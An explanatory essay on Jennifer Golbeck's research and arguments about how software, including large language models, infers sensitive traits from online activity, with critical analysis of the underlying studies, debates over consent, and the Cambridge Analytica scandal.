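# Jennifer Golbeck on algorithmic inference as a threat to privacy

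## How well can software infer private traits from ordinary online activity?

Jennifer Golbeck is an American computer scientist and journalist who studies what people's online activity reveals about them. She joined the University of Maryland in 2007 and is a professor in its College of Information. Her field is social network analysis, the study of people through the links between them. Her doctoral research was on trust between members of online networks, and she directed the university's Human–Computer Interaction Lab from 2011 to 2014. Her later research covers online harassment and extremism. She has also written about technology and privacy for general readers, mostly in *Slate*, and in 2013 she gave a TEDx talk on how much a person's Facebook activity reveals.

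The talk and the research behind it concern inference, the statistical prediction of something a person has not disclosed from data about what that person has done or shared. Inference becomes a privacy problem when it extends to sensitive traits, personal facts whose exposure can cause harm, such as sexual orientation, political views, health or drug use. Much of the early research used Facebook Likes, clicks that publicly endorse a page or post and leave a record of the user's tastes. Researchers also tried to predict personality, which psychologists commonly describe with the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (reliability and planning), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood).

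### Personality from a Facebook profile

In *Predicting Personality with Social Media*, Golbeck, Robles and Turner (2011) asked whether a Facebook profile could replace a personality questionnaire. They built a Facebook app that gave users a 45-question Big Five test while copying all the information in their profiles that was available to apps. In all, 279 people completed the test.

Most of the raw profile entries were too varied for statistics. Of the 279 users, 111 listed a religion, giving 82 different answers between them, so the researchers recorded only whether a person had listed one. They counted the characters in the entries for favourite books, films and activities. They used the friend list to find the number of friends and the density of the network, which is the share of possible friendships among a user's friends that exist. They estimated density from 2,000 sampled pairs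 of friends because Facebook cut off apps that ran too long.

The researchers also analysed what people wrote. They combined each user's status updates and self-descriptions into one text and ran it through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, work or swearing. The average user had written only 26.6 words. The researchers dropped the 112 people who had written fewer than ten, which left 167 people with an average of 42.6 words each.

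No single feature revealed much about personality. The strongest correlation in the study, 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, linked conscientiousness with words about social life. Extraverts had somewhat more friends (0.19) and looser networks (−0.22). Neuroticism went with a longer last name (0.18), which the paper suggests could be due to a lifetime of misspellings or to chance. Chance is a serious possibility, because testing about 70 features against five traits makes some 350 comparisons, and about 17 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The paper lists 18 features that passed it for at least one trait.

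The predictions combined 74 features per person. Golbeck and her co-authors used two algorithms. M5′ Rules sorts people with if-then rules and applies a separate equation to each group, while Gaussian Processes predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar features. They tested both by cross-validation, training the software on nine tenths of the people, predicting scores for the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column shows the error expected from guessing the average score for everyone, estimated from the published spread of scores.

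| Trait | Average error, M5′ Rules | Error if everyone gets the average score (estimate) | Correlation, M5′ Rules | Correlation, Gaussian Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.099 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Extraversion | 0.138 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.109 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | 0.127 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

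Golbeck and colleagues wrote that their software could predict each trait "to within 11% of its actual value". The 11% is an average, so many individual predictions were further off. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because most people score near the middle of the scale. Guessing the average score for everyone would have produced errors of roughly 11 to 17%, and for agreeableness the software barely improved on that.

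The correlations for M5′ Rules look more impressive, but they may be inflated. For each trait, the team first ran an ordinary regression across the features and then added its output as another feature. They did not report whether they repeated this step without the people whose scores they were predicting. If they ran it once on all 167 people, the features already contained information about those scores. This could have a large effect, since a regression with 69 meaningless features and 167 people would typically produce a correlation of about 0.6 with the scores it was fitted to. The near-zero results from Gaussian Processes on the same data are another reason for caution. The study does show that a small team with a free app could attempt such predictions from public profiles and two or three sentences of text.

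### Sensitive traits, and what "88%" means

Golbeck and the researcher Derek Hansen next developed a method for estimating the political leanings of Twitter users, which they first described in 2011 and published more fully in 2013. It starts with members of Congress, whose votes the liberal advocacy group Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) scores from conservative to liberal. The method uses those scores to estimate the leanings of users who follow several members, then combines the estimates for an organisation's followers to describe its audience. Golbeck and Hansen used it to place the audiences of major news outlets on the political spectrum without anyone in those audiences having to state a view. The method assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with, which is not true of journalists and opponents, and it works better for whole audiences than for individuals.

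The study that did most to establish inference as a privacy threat came from Cambridge in the same year, five years before the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica made such methods notorious. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed data from 58,466 American users of the Facebook app myPersonality who had volunteered their Likes and profiles. Many had also taken psychological tests or answered surveys.

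The researchers arranged the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. The table was almost all zeros and had too many columns for a regression to handle well, so they compressed it with singular-value decomposition, which finds the patterns by which Likes tend to occur together. This reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers, one for each of the strongest patterns. They kept only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, because they had data on fewer people for those traits. They then used linear regression to predict traits on a scale, such as age, and logistic regression to predict traits with two values, such as party, from these numbers.

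For traits with two possible values, the paper reports 95% for telling African Americans from white Americans, 93% for gender, 88% for sexual orientation among men and 75% among women, 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans, and 82% for telling Christians from Muslims. The figures for substance use and relationship status were between 65% and 73%. The lowest figure, 60%, was for whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21.

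The University of Cambridge press release described the models as "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", but the figure in the paper is the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve (AUC), not the percentage of men classified correctly, as most readers would assume. It means that if one gay man and one straight man are chosen at random, the model correctly identifies which is more likely to be gay 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

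Software in real use is not given such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the data counted as gay, so software that labelled every man straight would be right about 95.7% of them without inferring anything. Among 10,000 such men, 430 would be gay. If the model's scores form bell curves of equal width in both groups, an AUC of 88% allows a cut-off that correctly flags 80% of the gay men and wrongly flags 20% of the straight men. It would flag 344 gay men and 1,914 straight men, so about 85% of the men flagged would be straight. A stricter cut-off that flags only 2% of straight men would flag about 150 gay men and 191 straight men, and miss nearly two thirds of the gay men. The party figure is less affected because the groups are closer in size. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 85% means getting about 77% of people right in an evenly split group.

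A second limit is that Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the profile field where users state whom they are interested in, so every man labelled gay had already disclosed it on Facebook. Men who hide their orientation may behave differently online, and the study could not test the model on them. Still, the model drew mostly on Likes for popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had clicked explicit Likes such as "Gay Marriage", so avoiding such pages would have protected people very little.

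Personality and intelligence were harder to predict. Predicted openness correlated with tested openness at 0.43, extraversion at 0.40 and intelligence at 0.39, and the other personality traits did worse. The best predictors of high intelligence included a Like for curly fries, which gave Golbeck's talk its title. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the differences in people's intelligence scores, which is enough to help target advertising but far too little to judge an applicant. According to the paper, the openness result nearly matches the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire, but 0.50 is low for a test, so the comparison makes the software look more accurate than it is.

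In a subsample of 500 people with at least 300 Likes each, predictions based on even one random Like were more accurate than guessing. Accuracy improved with more Likes, but each added less than the one before.

Golbeck (2016), in *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, tested Receptiviti, a commercial service that predicts Big Five scores from text with methods tied to LIWC. She used four sets of social media posts from nearly 9,000 users whose personality scores she already had. The average errors were between 15 and 30%, larger than those of other published algorithms. They also look larger than the lazy guesser's errors would have been in her 2011 sample, though the samples differ. Her preliminary analysis suggested that the tool might still rank groups of people correctly against each other. That may be enough for many uses, such as an advertiser comparing two audiences, but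 errors of this size would be unacceptable in a decision about one person.

### What language models can infer

Earlier systems had to learn from people whose traits the researchers already knew, and each system could predict only the traits it had been trained to predict. A large language model has learned many of the same associations from its training text, so anyone can ask it to guess a person's traits. In an early test, Peters and Matz gave Facebook users' status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no training examples. Their paper, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), reports an average correlation of 0.29 between the models' estimates and the users' own Big Five scores.

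The best recent evidence on a sensitive trait comes from *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models could infer a writer's political party. The researchers found 3,511 debaters on Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, they sampled 1,000 well-received commenters from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, then collected what those people had written outside both forums. They asked GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to name each writer's likely party and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

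The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines how many of a party's members the model finds with how often it is right when it names that party. Guessing would score 0.5 here, and a perfect model would score 1. GPT-4o scored only about 0.62 to 0.65 from a single text. It did better when the researchers combined many guesses about the same person and counted only the most confident ones. For Reddit users, it then scored 0.80 on writing outside the politics category, only slightly below its 0.83 on political writing. For Debate.org users, the scores were 0.69 and 0.75.

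Some of that writing was still political, since people argue about abortion under "Health" and taxes under "Economics". Lee and colleagues tested for this by removing texts with explicit political content, and the models still performed well. Texts about religion and science revealed more about people's politics than texts about sport, music or fashion. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were also associated with confident predictions.

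In evenly split groups, an F1 of 0.80 means roughly 80% of people were sorted correctly, close to what the Cambridge Likes model would have achieved in predicting party. Accuracy has therefore changed less than the effort required, since GPT-4o needed no labelled users to learn from. The Reddit figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because active members of partisan forums are easier to place than the average voter and the test left out independents. But both models date from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

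Two studies from 2026 disagree about how well software can infer personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people from streams of spontaneous thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by others who know the person. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*, the researchers did not directly compare the models with friends or family of the same participants.

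Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had almost no success with the same simple approach in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5 mini interviews with 518 adults, averaging nearly 3,000 words each, and its scores correlated with the Big Five test at between −0.09 and 0.16. After GPT-4.1 mini was trained on 80% of the interviews, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest, but it still failed on openness. Zhu and colleagues suggest that free-flowing narrative may reveal more than answers to set questions. Their personality test was also crude, with only ten questions for five traits. They pooled firefighters, patients, students and others who had answered different interview questions, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise the group. Neither study used ordinary online posts, so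 the modest 0.29 from Facebook updates remains the closer guide to what a profile reveals about personality.

Images and video are a newer source. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already posted online. They asked models that process both images and text to infer seven facts about each creator, and had 60 human volunteers guess the same facts. The results were mixed, although the paper calls the models' ability superhuman. Qwen-VL-Max, an Alibaba model that processed the full videos and usually gave an answer, beat the volunteers on gender (79% against 67%) and occupation (35% against 30%) but did worse on age (50% against 56%) and income (18% against 23%). The striking scores came from models that mostly declined to answer. GPT-4o mini was right about occupation 77% of the time when it guessed, but it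 guessed in only 3.5% of cases.

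## Why does Golbeck think consent fails to protect people?

The usual safeguard against unwanted inference is consent. Under consent-based privacy, a company may use personal data once it has told people about the use and they have agreed, which in practice often means a click beneath a long privacy policy. Golbeck set out her objections in *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think* (2013), her talk at TEDxMidAtlantic. She expanded on them in *The Erosion of Privacy on the Social Web* (2014), an interview with the psychologist David Van Nuys for his podcast Shrink Rap Radio. She speaks mostly of control, and the word "consenting" comes up only once in the talk, but her remarks add up to an argument about consent with four steps:

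1. Harmless acts, such as clicking a Like, carry statistical information about sensitive traits.
2. What an act reveals depends on what huge numbers of other people have done, and often has nothing to do with its content.
3. Users therefore cannot know what their own acts reveal.
4. Users who did know would still have no way to stop companies from using the information.

If she is right, people who click "agree" do not know what they are agreeing to, and knowing would not help them much.

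Golbeck says small acts can reveal a lot about a person because there are so many people to compare. She told Van Nuys that psychologists used to look for links between habits and personality in groups of about a hundred people, whereas Facebook by then had 1.4 billion users. With that much data, software can detect patterns too faint for a person to notice. She told her TEDx audience that she and her colleagues could predict traits including personality, sexual orientation and intelligence "really well". This overstates the published results for personality and intelligence.

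Sinan Aral, an expert on how information spreads through social networks, raised a different doubt in Science News in March 2013. Kosinski and colleagues had not compared their predictions with predictions from easily available facts, and Aral asked whether a person's age, state and gender might predict their party just as well. If so, Likes would be less remarkable as evidence. They would still threaten privacy, because a stranger who doesn't know those facts can infer several of them from Likes.

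### Curly fries

Golbeck's main example for the second step is the Facebook page for curly fries, one of the Likes that best predicted high intelligence in the Cambridge study. The University of Cambridge described the link as strong in a press release, while Science News called it weak. "Weak" is more accurate, since even all of a person's Likes together predicted intelligence only moderately.

Her explanation starts with homophily, the tendency of people to have friends who resemble them. Suppose the person who created the curly fries page, or one of the first to like it, happened to be clever. That person's friends, who were also cleverer than average, saw the Like. Some of them liked the page too, and the Like spread from friend to friend, much as a cold does, through a part of the network where clever people were common. Software can later match a new fan's behaviour to that of many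 high scorers without any information about what curly fries are.

Golbeck presented this as a hypothesis, and no published study appears to have tested it. A proper test would need the order in which people liked the page, the friendships between them and their intelligence scores. Kosinski told Science News that he was eager to explore the link. The evidence on parts of the mechanism is mixed.

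The best support comes from *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019), which reports two experiments with 4,581 participants. Democrats and Republicans gave their views on a series of issues on parallel websites, some of which showed how earlier visitors had answered. On those sites, the party of the first person to evaluate an issue strongly predicted which party ended up favouring it, and the same issue could become liberal on one site and conservative on another. An early accident can therefore create a lasting link between an opinion and a group. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy had earlier shown by computer simulation, in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, that homophily and social influence can turn a tiny link between lifestyle and ideology into a large one.

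Real Facebook pages may not grow this way, however. In *Gesundheit! Modeling Contagion through Facebook News Feed*, Sun, Rosenn and colleagues traced the fans of 262,985 pages created in 2008. They recorded a link whenever someone became a fan within 24 hours of seeing that a friend had done so. Some chains ran to 82 levels, which fits Golbeck's picture of a spreading cold. But large groups of fans formed when many short chains merged. On pages with more than 1,000 fans, an average of 14.8% of the people in the largest connected group had arrived independently, presumably through a search or an advertisement.

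This is a problem for the one-clever-founder explanation, because about 1,480 fans in a connected group of 10,000 would have started on their own. One person can easily be much cleverer than average by chance, but the average IQ of 1,480 people picked at random will almost always fall within one point of the population's. Chance could skew the average on a large page only if a few early fans brought in far more people than the rest did. It could skew the average on a small page more easily.

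Two friends may like the same page because one copied the other or because similar people tend to become friends (homophily), and researchers usually find it hard to tell which. According to Harvard Gazette's *Taste test* (2012), the sociologist Kevin Lewis and two co-authors studied Facebook friends and found that people who shared tastes in music and films were more likely to become friends, but that few of those tastes then spread from friend to friend.

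Demographics offer a simpler explanation. Ruch, Zhang and Macy (2022), in *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook*, collected Facebook's counts of how many liberals and conservatives followed 14,579 interests. Some of the interests that looked most liberal, up to 97.9%, were Black artists and performers, who had many Black fans, and Black Americans lean liberal. When the researchers adjusted for race, education, age, gender and income, the political slant of interests shrank by about 27%, and those artists were no longer among the most partisan. Similarly, curly fries might have appealed to students, who might also have scored well on the test. But most of the slant survived the adjustment, and DellaPosta and colleagues likewise found in decades of survey data that demographics alone could not explain most lifestyle differences between liberals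 and conservatives.

Golbeck's argument does not depend on her explanation of the link. Someone looking at a picture of curly fries could not have guessed it, whether it arose from a clever founder, a student audience or luck. But her argument does require that what many other acts reveal be equally hard to guess, and the Cambridge list is mixed. Liking "Science" also predicted high intelligence, which any user could have guessed.

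Events after the study appeared strengthen her third step. Abel reported in *Liking curly fries could indicate high intelligence, study finds* that new fans rushed to the page, apparently to look clever. As more of them joined, a Like could indicate less about anyone, including people who had clicked it years earlier. What a Like reveals can change after the click because of what strangers do, so even a perfect explanation at the moment of consent could go out of date.

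### The Target story

Golbeck's other well-known example is about the retailer Target. In her telling, it sent a 15-year-old girl coupons for baby bottles, nappies and cribs two weeks before she told her parents that she was pregnant. Her father complained to the store and later apologised. Target had calculated a "pregnancy score" from its customers' purchases, using ordinary signs such as buying more vitamins than usual or a handbag big enough to hold nappies.

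Golbeck credits *Forbes*, but the *Forbes* article, by Kashmir Hill, retold a story from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, which Charles Duhigg published in *The New York Times Magazine* in February 2012. Duhigg's version differs in its details. He wrote that the father walked into a store outside Minneapolis and that the daughter was in high school, but he did not give her age. In his account, the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, and the father admitted that his daughter was due in August. Duhigg heard the story from an employee who took part in the conversation, and he named neither the family nor the employee.

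Duhigg had better evidence for the score itself, because Andrew Pole, the Target statistician who built it, told him how. Pole started with women who had given their due dates when they joined the store's baby registry. He studied how their shopping changed during pregnancy and found about 25 products that together let him predict whether a shopper was pregnant. The roomy handbag, though, belonged to an invented shopper whom Duhigg used to illustrate the method. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but would not go through them one by one.

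The anecdote is weak evidence that the score worked well, since nobody has shown that the girl received the coupons because of her score. In the *Financial Times* in 2014, the economist Tim Harford pointed out that the story leaves out all the women who received baby coupons and were not pregnant. Golbeck told Van Nuys that Target began to mix in offers for things like lawnmowers so that customers would not realise it had singled them out. But the statistician Kaiser Fung suggested to Harford that Target mixed its offers because it knew many of the recipients would not be pregnant.

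The registry matters more to Golbeck's argument than the girl does, because women who told Target that they were pregnant enabled it to make guesses about women who had not. Even if a customer kept her pregnancy to herself, Target could use what other customers had disclosed to guess it from the vitamins she bought.

### A company that rates job applicants

Golbeck illustrates the danger with a business she says she could start if she got bored of being a professor. It would predict whether job applicants use drugs, drink too much or work well in teams, and sell the reports to employers. Applicants would have no control over this use of their data. She told Van Nuys that she presents the idea as a joke, but that the company was technically possible. She also said that, as far as anyone knew, no business was yet using predictions about drug use or heavy drinking. But after her talk, people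 had written to ask about adding such predictions to credit reports, and about finding likely users of a particular drug to send them health warnings.

In 2018 Drew Harwell reported in *The Washington Post* on a version of this business, a Californian start-up called Predictim that used babysitters' social media accounts to rate their risk of drug abuse and bullying. The company asked for consent, but it told sitters who declined that the parent could not hire them until they agreed. Golbeck had described the same pressure in her interview. During the recession, some employers told applicants to log in to their Facebook and email accounts during job interviews, and people who needed the job complied. These applicants knew what they were handing over, but they had no real chance to refuse, and better information would not have given them one.

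Golbeck also worries that such a company would often be wrong. Some predictions are right about 75% of the time, she told Van Nuys, and she objected to the burden this puts on everyone else: "I shouldn't have to prove that I'm not a drug user". The problem is worse than 75% suggests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants use drugs, and the tool is right about 75% of the users and 75% of the non-users. It would flag about 75 users and 225 non-users, so about three-quarters of the people it flagged would not use drugs.

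| | Use drugs | Do not use drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Cleared by the tool | 25 | 675 | 700 |

Three in four of the people flagged as drug users are not users, because non-users outnumber users nine to one. The assumed 75% accuracy is higher than the Cambridge model achieved for drug use.

An employer might buy the reports anyway. Drug users make up 10% of applicants but only 3.6% of those the tool clears. An employer with plenty of applicants gets fewer drug users and loses little by turning away 225 people who did nothing wrong. Those people suffer almost all the harm from the errors, and they may never learn why they were rejected. The company therefore has little commercial reason to correct its mistakes.

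Golbeck unintentionally gave a milder example during the interview. She had run the Twitter account of Van Nuys's podcast through one of her tools, which gave him an extremely high score for worry. Van Nuys was able to explain, as a job applicant would not have been, that he used the account only to announce interviews. Golbeck suggested that words about anxiety in the interview titles might have raised the score, though Van Nuys joked that his wife would agree with it anyway.

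### What Golbeck wants from consent

Golbeck does not oppose inference or consent. She told her TEDx audience that she wanted people to be "informed and consenting users" of the tools she and other scientists develop. She said that if people chose to keep their data private and her methods stopped working, she would count that as success, because her aim is to improve how people interact online.

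She also thinks much personalisation is useful. A search for pizza delivery in New York should not bring up restaurants in France. She told Van Nuys that, as a single woman of 37, she kept seeing advertisements for dating sites and fertility treatments, which she did not want, and would rather have seen advertisements for shoes. She objected that people had no choice, and thought anyone willing to accept a worse experience of the web in exchange for privacy should be able to do so. She advised listeners not to be paranoid, since "so far there's not a lot of terrible things being done", and to concentrate on protecting what matters to them.

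She is therefore criticizing consent as it works now, and her ideal is still a user who understands and agrees. That ideal is in tension with her third step, which holds that people cannot understand what their data reveals. If they cannot, it is hard to see how they could become informed. She answers that software could work out what a piece of information would help others predict, and warn people before they share it.

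### Can consent be repaired?

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, doubts that better information would be enough. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that even rational and well-informed people cannot protect themselves by making one decision at a time. Too many organisations hold data about them, and much of the harm comes from combining seemingly harmless pieces of data that people gave up at different times. Golbeck's warnings would face both problems, because they would add to the number of decisions and could cover only predictions that someone already knew how to make.

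But Solove did not want to abolish consent either. A law that banned risky uses of data would also stop people from agreeing to uses they want, a conflict he called the consent dilemma. He was more severe in *Murky Consent* (2024), arguing that consent in privacy law is mostly a fiction, and that the law should let consent authorise only limited uses while holding companies to duties such as loyalty.

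The information scientists Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum raised a further objection in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). Companies can learn a pattern from the minority who disclose a trait and then apply it to everyone else, as Target did with its baby registry, so refusing to disclose the trait protects a person very little. A defender of consent can reply that the company still needs some data about the person who refused, such as a purchase history. A rule requiring permission for the inference itself, not only for data collection, would solve much of this problem if regulators could enforce it.

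Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, defended notice in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012). He accepted that long written policies fail but denied that this proves all notice fails. Design can inform people without text, as when a phone camera's shutter sound alerts people nearby. A company can also show users the profile it has built of them. This helps Golbeck's case, because a list of a company's actual guesses would tell users more than any description of its methods. Valid consent also doesn't require complete understanding. Patients agree to surgery without knowing much biology, if someone explains the main risks. But a surgeon must act in the patient's interest, while a company that sells reports to employers has no such obligation to the applicants. Solove's proposed duties address this weakness in the comparison.

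Two replies to Golbeck's talk addressed this imbalance of power in June 2014. In HuffPost's *Big Data, Democracy and The Path Not Taken*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) praised the talk for showing people how little control they have. But she doubted that individuals with better tools could win a technological arms race against companies whose profits depend on their helplessness. *Navigating the 'Fog of Data Ignorance'* (2014) was more favorable to tools for choice and consent, but it also argued that the burden cannot rest on individuals alone. It noted that sensors now record people even when they do nothing as deliberate as clicking a Like, so there is no obvious moment to warn them.

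Golbeck's ideal works best where people lose little by refusing. Someone who learns that a shop is guessing her taste in shoes can say no and lose only some relevant advertisements. It works less well in hiring. An applicant who understood the drug-use tool perfectly, and agreed to it because she needed the work, would have given informed consent in the literal sense. If she did not use drugs, the tool would still have a one-in-four chance of flagging her.

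## What did Golbeck say about Cambridge Analytica, and was she right?

The 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Republican campaigns in the United States, brought Golbeck's warnings a much larger audience. The firm, part of the British group SCL, sold "psychographic" profiles, which added estimates of voters' personalities to ordinary political data.

Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who had written a personality quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell data from the app, or predictions made from it, to SCL. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reported in its final letter to Parliament about its investigation that some 300,000 people had used the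 app (ICO, 2020). Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each user.

Nearly all of the people in the data were there only because a friend had installed an app. Until May 2015, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends even if only that user had installed the app. According to the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc* (2020), Facebook for a time allowed this by default, so anyone who objected had to change a setting. Facebook also promised that an app would use a friend's information only in connection with the person who had given permission.

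Kogan's sale broke Facebook's rules, but the company learned of it only in December 2015, from a media inquiry. It told those involved to delete the data and accepted their word that they had. The story became a scandal on 17 March 2018, when *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported it. *The Guardian*'s headline called it a "major data breach", as Hendrix recalled in *The Cambridge Analytica Scandal, Five Years On* (2023).

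Much of the coverage merged two wrongs: taking people's data without permission, and inferring their traits from it. The *Observer* story quoted in MediaWell's *Week Round-Up* (2018) described both in one sentence, about information "taken without authorisation" and used to profile voters. But either can happen alone. An app that copied friends' birthdays and never analysed them would take data without inferring anything, while the Cambridge researchers of 2013 had inferred traits from data that volunteers gave them. Facebook could stop apps from taking friend data by changing its software, but that would not prevent inference from what people share willingly, which was the subject of Golbeck's talk.

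### "Cassandra moment"

Golbeck discussed Cambridge Analytica at length in Young's *How Facebook Can Improve Privacy By Talking More With Academics* (2018), an April interview for the education news site EdSurge. She called the previous month her "Cassandra moment", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and said that people now had to believe her. She used the phrase again that July in *What to Know, and Do, About Protecting Your Online Data*, an interview for CASE, an association of education professionals. She also talked about the firm's closure on the podcast Knowledge at Wharton.

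Golbeck deserves more credit for foreseeing the misuse of inference than for foreseeing the misuse of friend data. Her 2013 talk was about Likes, though the abuse she imagined was in hiring, not elections. She told Young that she used to show her students how easily an app could take friend data, but many others knew about this too. "Any developer has known for a long time that this was possible," she told CASE.

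In 2014, Golbeck advised Van Nuys's listeners not to be paranoid, but she also told Van Nuys, "We need outrage," because she thought only public pressure would change the law. By July 2018, she had come to believe that serious abuse was already happening. Her advice then was to "assume the worst", and she predicted that worse cases than Cambridge Analytica would come to light.

Some of Golbeck's alarm in 2018 was about Facebook's own data collection. People who downloaded their Facebook archives found text messages and call logs from their phones. Facebook had also kept videos that people recorded in the app but never posted, which surprised even her. She believed technology companies kept users ignorant on purpose, though she offered no evidence about their motives.

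She also told Young that Cambridge Analytica had cited her research papers, "which kind of creeps me out". She did not name the papers or say where the firm had cited them. The claim is plausible, since she was among the first to publish on predicting personality from Facebook, but a citation would not show that the firm used her methods. A closer precedent was myPersonality, the Cambridge app behind the 2013 study. Richterich recounts in *How Data-driven Research Fuelled the Cambridge Analytica Controversy* (2018) that Kogan asked two of its researchers, David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski, for their database and model on SCL's behalf. They did not reach a deal. Kogan said they disagreed about payment, while according to other accounts the two researchers had ethical concerns. Kogan then built a similar quiz himself.

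### Friend data and the case for researchers

When Golbeck spoke to Young about wrongdoing, she mainly criticized the taking of data. She was less worried about people who installed an app, since they "knew that something was going on", than about their friends. Collecting the friends' data took "literally one line of code", and it gave developers information about people who had never agreed to this. Her complaint here is simpler than the one in her talk, because nobody had asked the 87 million people whose data Kogan collected, apart from the quiz takers, to agree to anything.

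Golbeck had built Facebook apps in the same period, with approval from her university's ethics board and strict rules on how she could use the data. Apps commonly collected information about people who had not installed them. Her own 2011 study did so by checking which of a user's friends were friends with each other. She said she followed Facebook's rule against passing data on, but that Facebook had no way of knowing whether she did. She remembered thinking that she could easily keep a copy and do whatever she liked with it.

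Golbeck feared that Facebook would respond to the scandal by cutting off academics. "Researchers aren't the problem," she said. Her ethics board required a schedule for destroying personal data and asked how she would encrypt it, who would have access and whether she would lock the office. Companies that built apps faced no such review and could sell what they collected. She argued that if Facebook let only its own staff study its data, nobody independent would be looking for misuse.

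Her defence of academics is too generous. She described Kogan as "this guy at Cambridge Analytica", but he was a university researcher who sold the data through his own company. The University of Cambridge's ethics review did reject his 2015 request to use the company's data in academic research, according to a university statement that Richterich quotes, but by then he had already supplied SCL with data.

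In a second case, Facebook banned myPersonality in August 2018. Ime Archibong, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in *An Update on Our App Investigation* (2018) that the company did so because the app had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place" and its operators had refused an audit. He also wrote that Facebook had no evidence that the app had taken friend data. Facebook had an interest in directing blame elsewhere. Still, the myPersonality project had supplied the best-known evidence for Golbeck's warnings. Her point about independent scrutiny still holds after both cases, but university researchers evidently need checks on what happens to data after it leaves the study.

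### Should Facebook have foreseen it?

Golbeck did not hold Facebook responsible for everything. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had broken its rules, and she accepted that the company changed those rules whenever something went wrong. But she complained that it waited for something to go wrong first, which she thought was irresponsible for a company that looked after so much personal information.

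She developed the criticism a year later in *The Trouble With Facebook*, an interview with her university's news site, Maryland Today. She said Facebook still behaved like "some guys in a garage making a startup", although it earned more than many countries. She blamed business decisions more than technology. She also thought a workforce with more women and people of colour would have anticipated abuse, because those groups experienced it "all the time". Facebook was then expecting a fine of up to $5 billion, and its share price had risen after it announced this. Golbeck doubted that even this fine would hurt the company, and said its near-monopoly on user data made it hard for people to leave.

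The court record supports much of her criticism. Facebook told the Massachusetts Superior Court that it had run an enforcement programme against developers since about 2012 and monitored apps proactively, yet it missed the collection of data on tens of millions of people. After finding out, it kept seeking Cambridge Analytica's business and let the firm run advertising campaigns until early 2018.

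In April 2014, before Kogan signed his contract, Facebook announced that it would end unrestricted access to friend data. The next month it refused his request to keep the wider access. But it gave existing apps a year to adjust, and the ICO found that Kogan went on collecting data during that year.

In the same 2019 interview, Golbeck said that Facebook's internal use of people's data to target advertisements was "very different" from the scandals, and that the company could have avoided all of them. This distinction holds if the wrong is giving data to outsiders, but it is harder to reconcile with her 2013 argument, which applies equally to inferences that Facebook makes itself.

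### Did thousands of other apps do the same?

Golbeck told Young she was sure that "hundreds of companies, if not thousands of apps" had done the same kind of thing. This is very likely true if she meant collecting friend data. More than nine million apps and websites had connected to the old platform by March 2012, and even if only one in a thousand had collected friend data, that would be more than 9,000. The evidence is much weaker if she meant selling the data or otherwise misusing it.

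*An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019) reported that Facebook had reviewed millions of apps since the scandal and suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 developers, by September 2019. Those numbers resemble Golbeck's, but they do not confirm her guess, because many of the apps were unreleased tests and many developers had just not answered Facebook's questions. Archibong wrote that Facebook had confirmed no misuse beyond the cases it had already made public.

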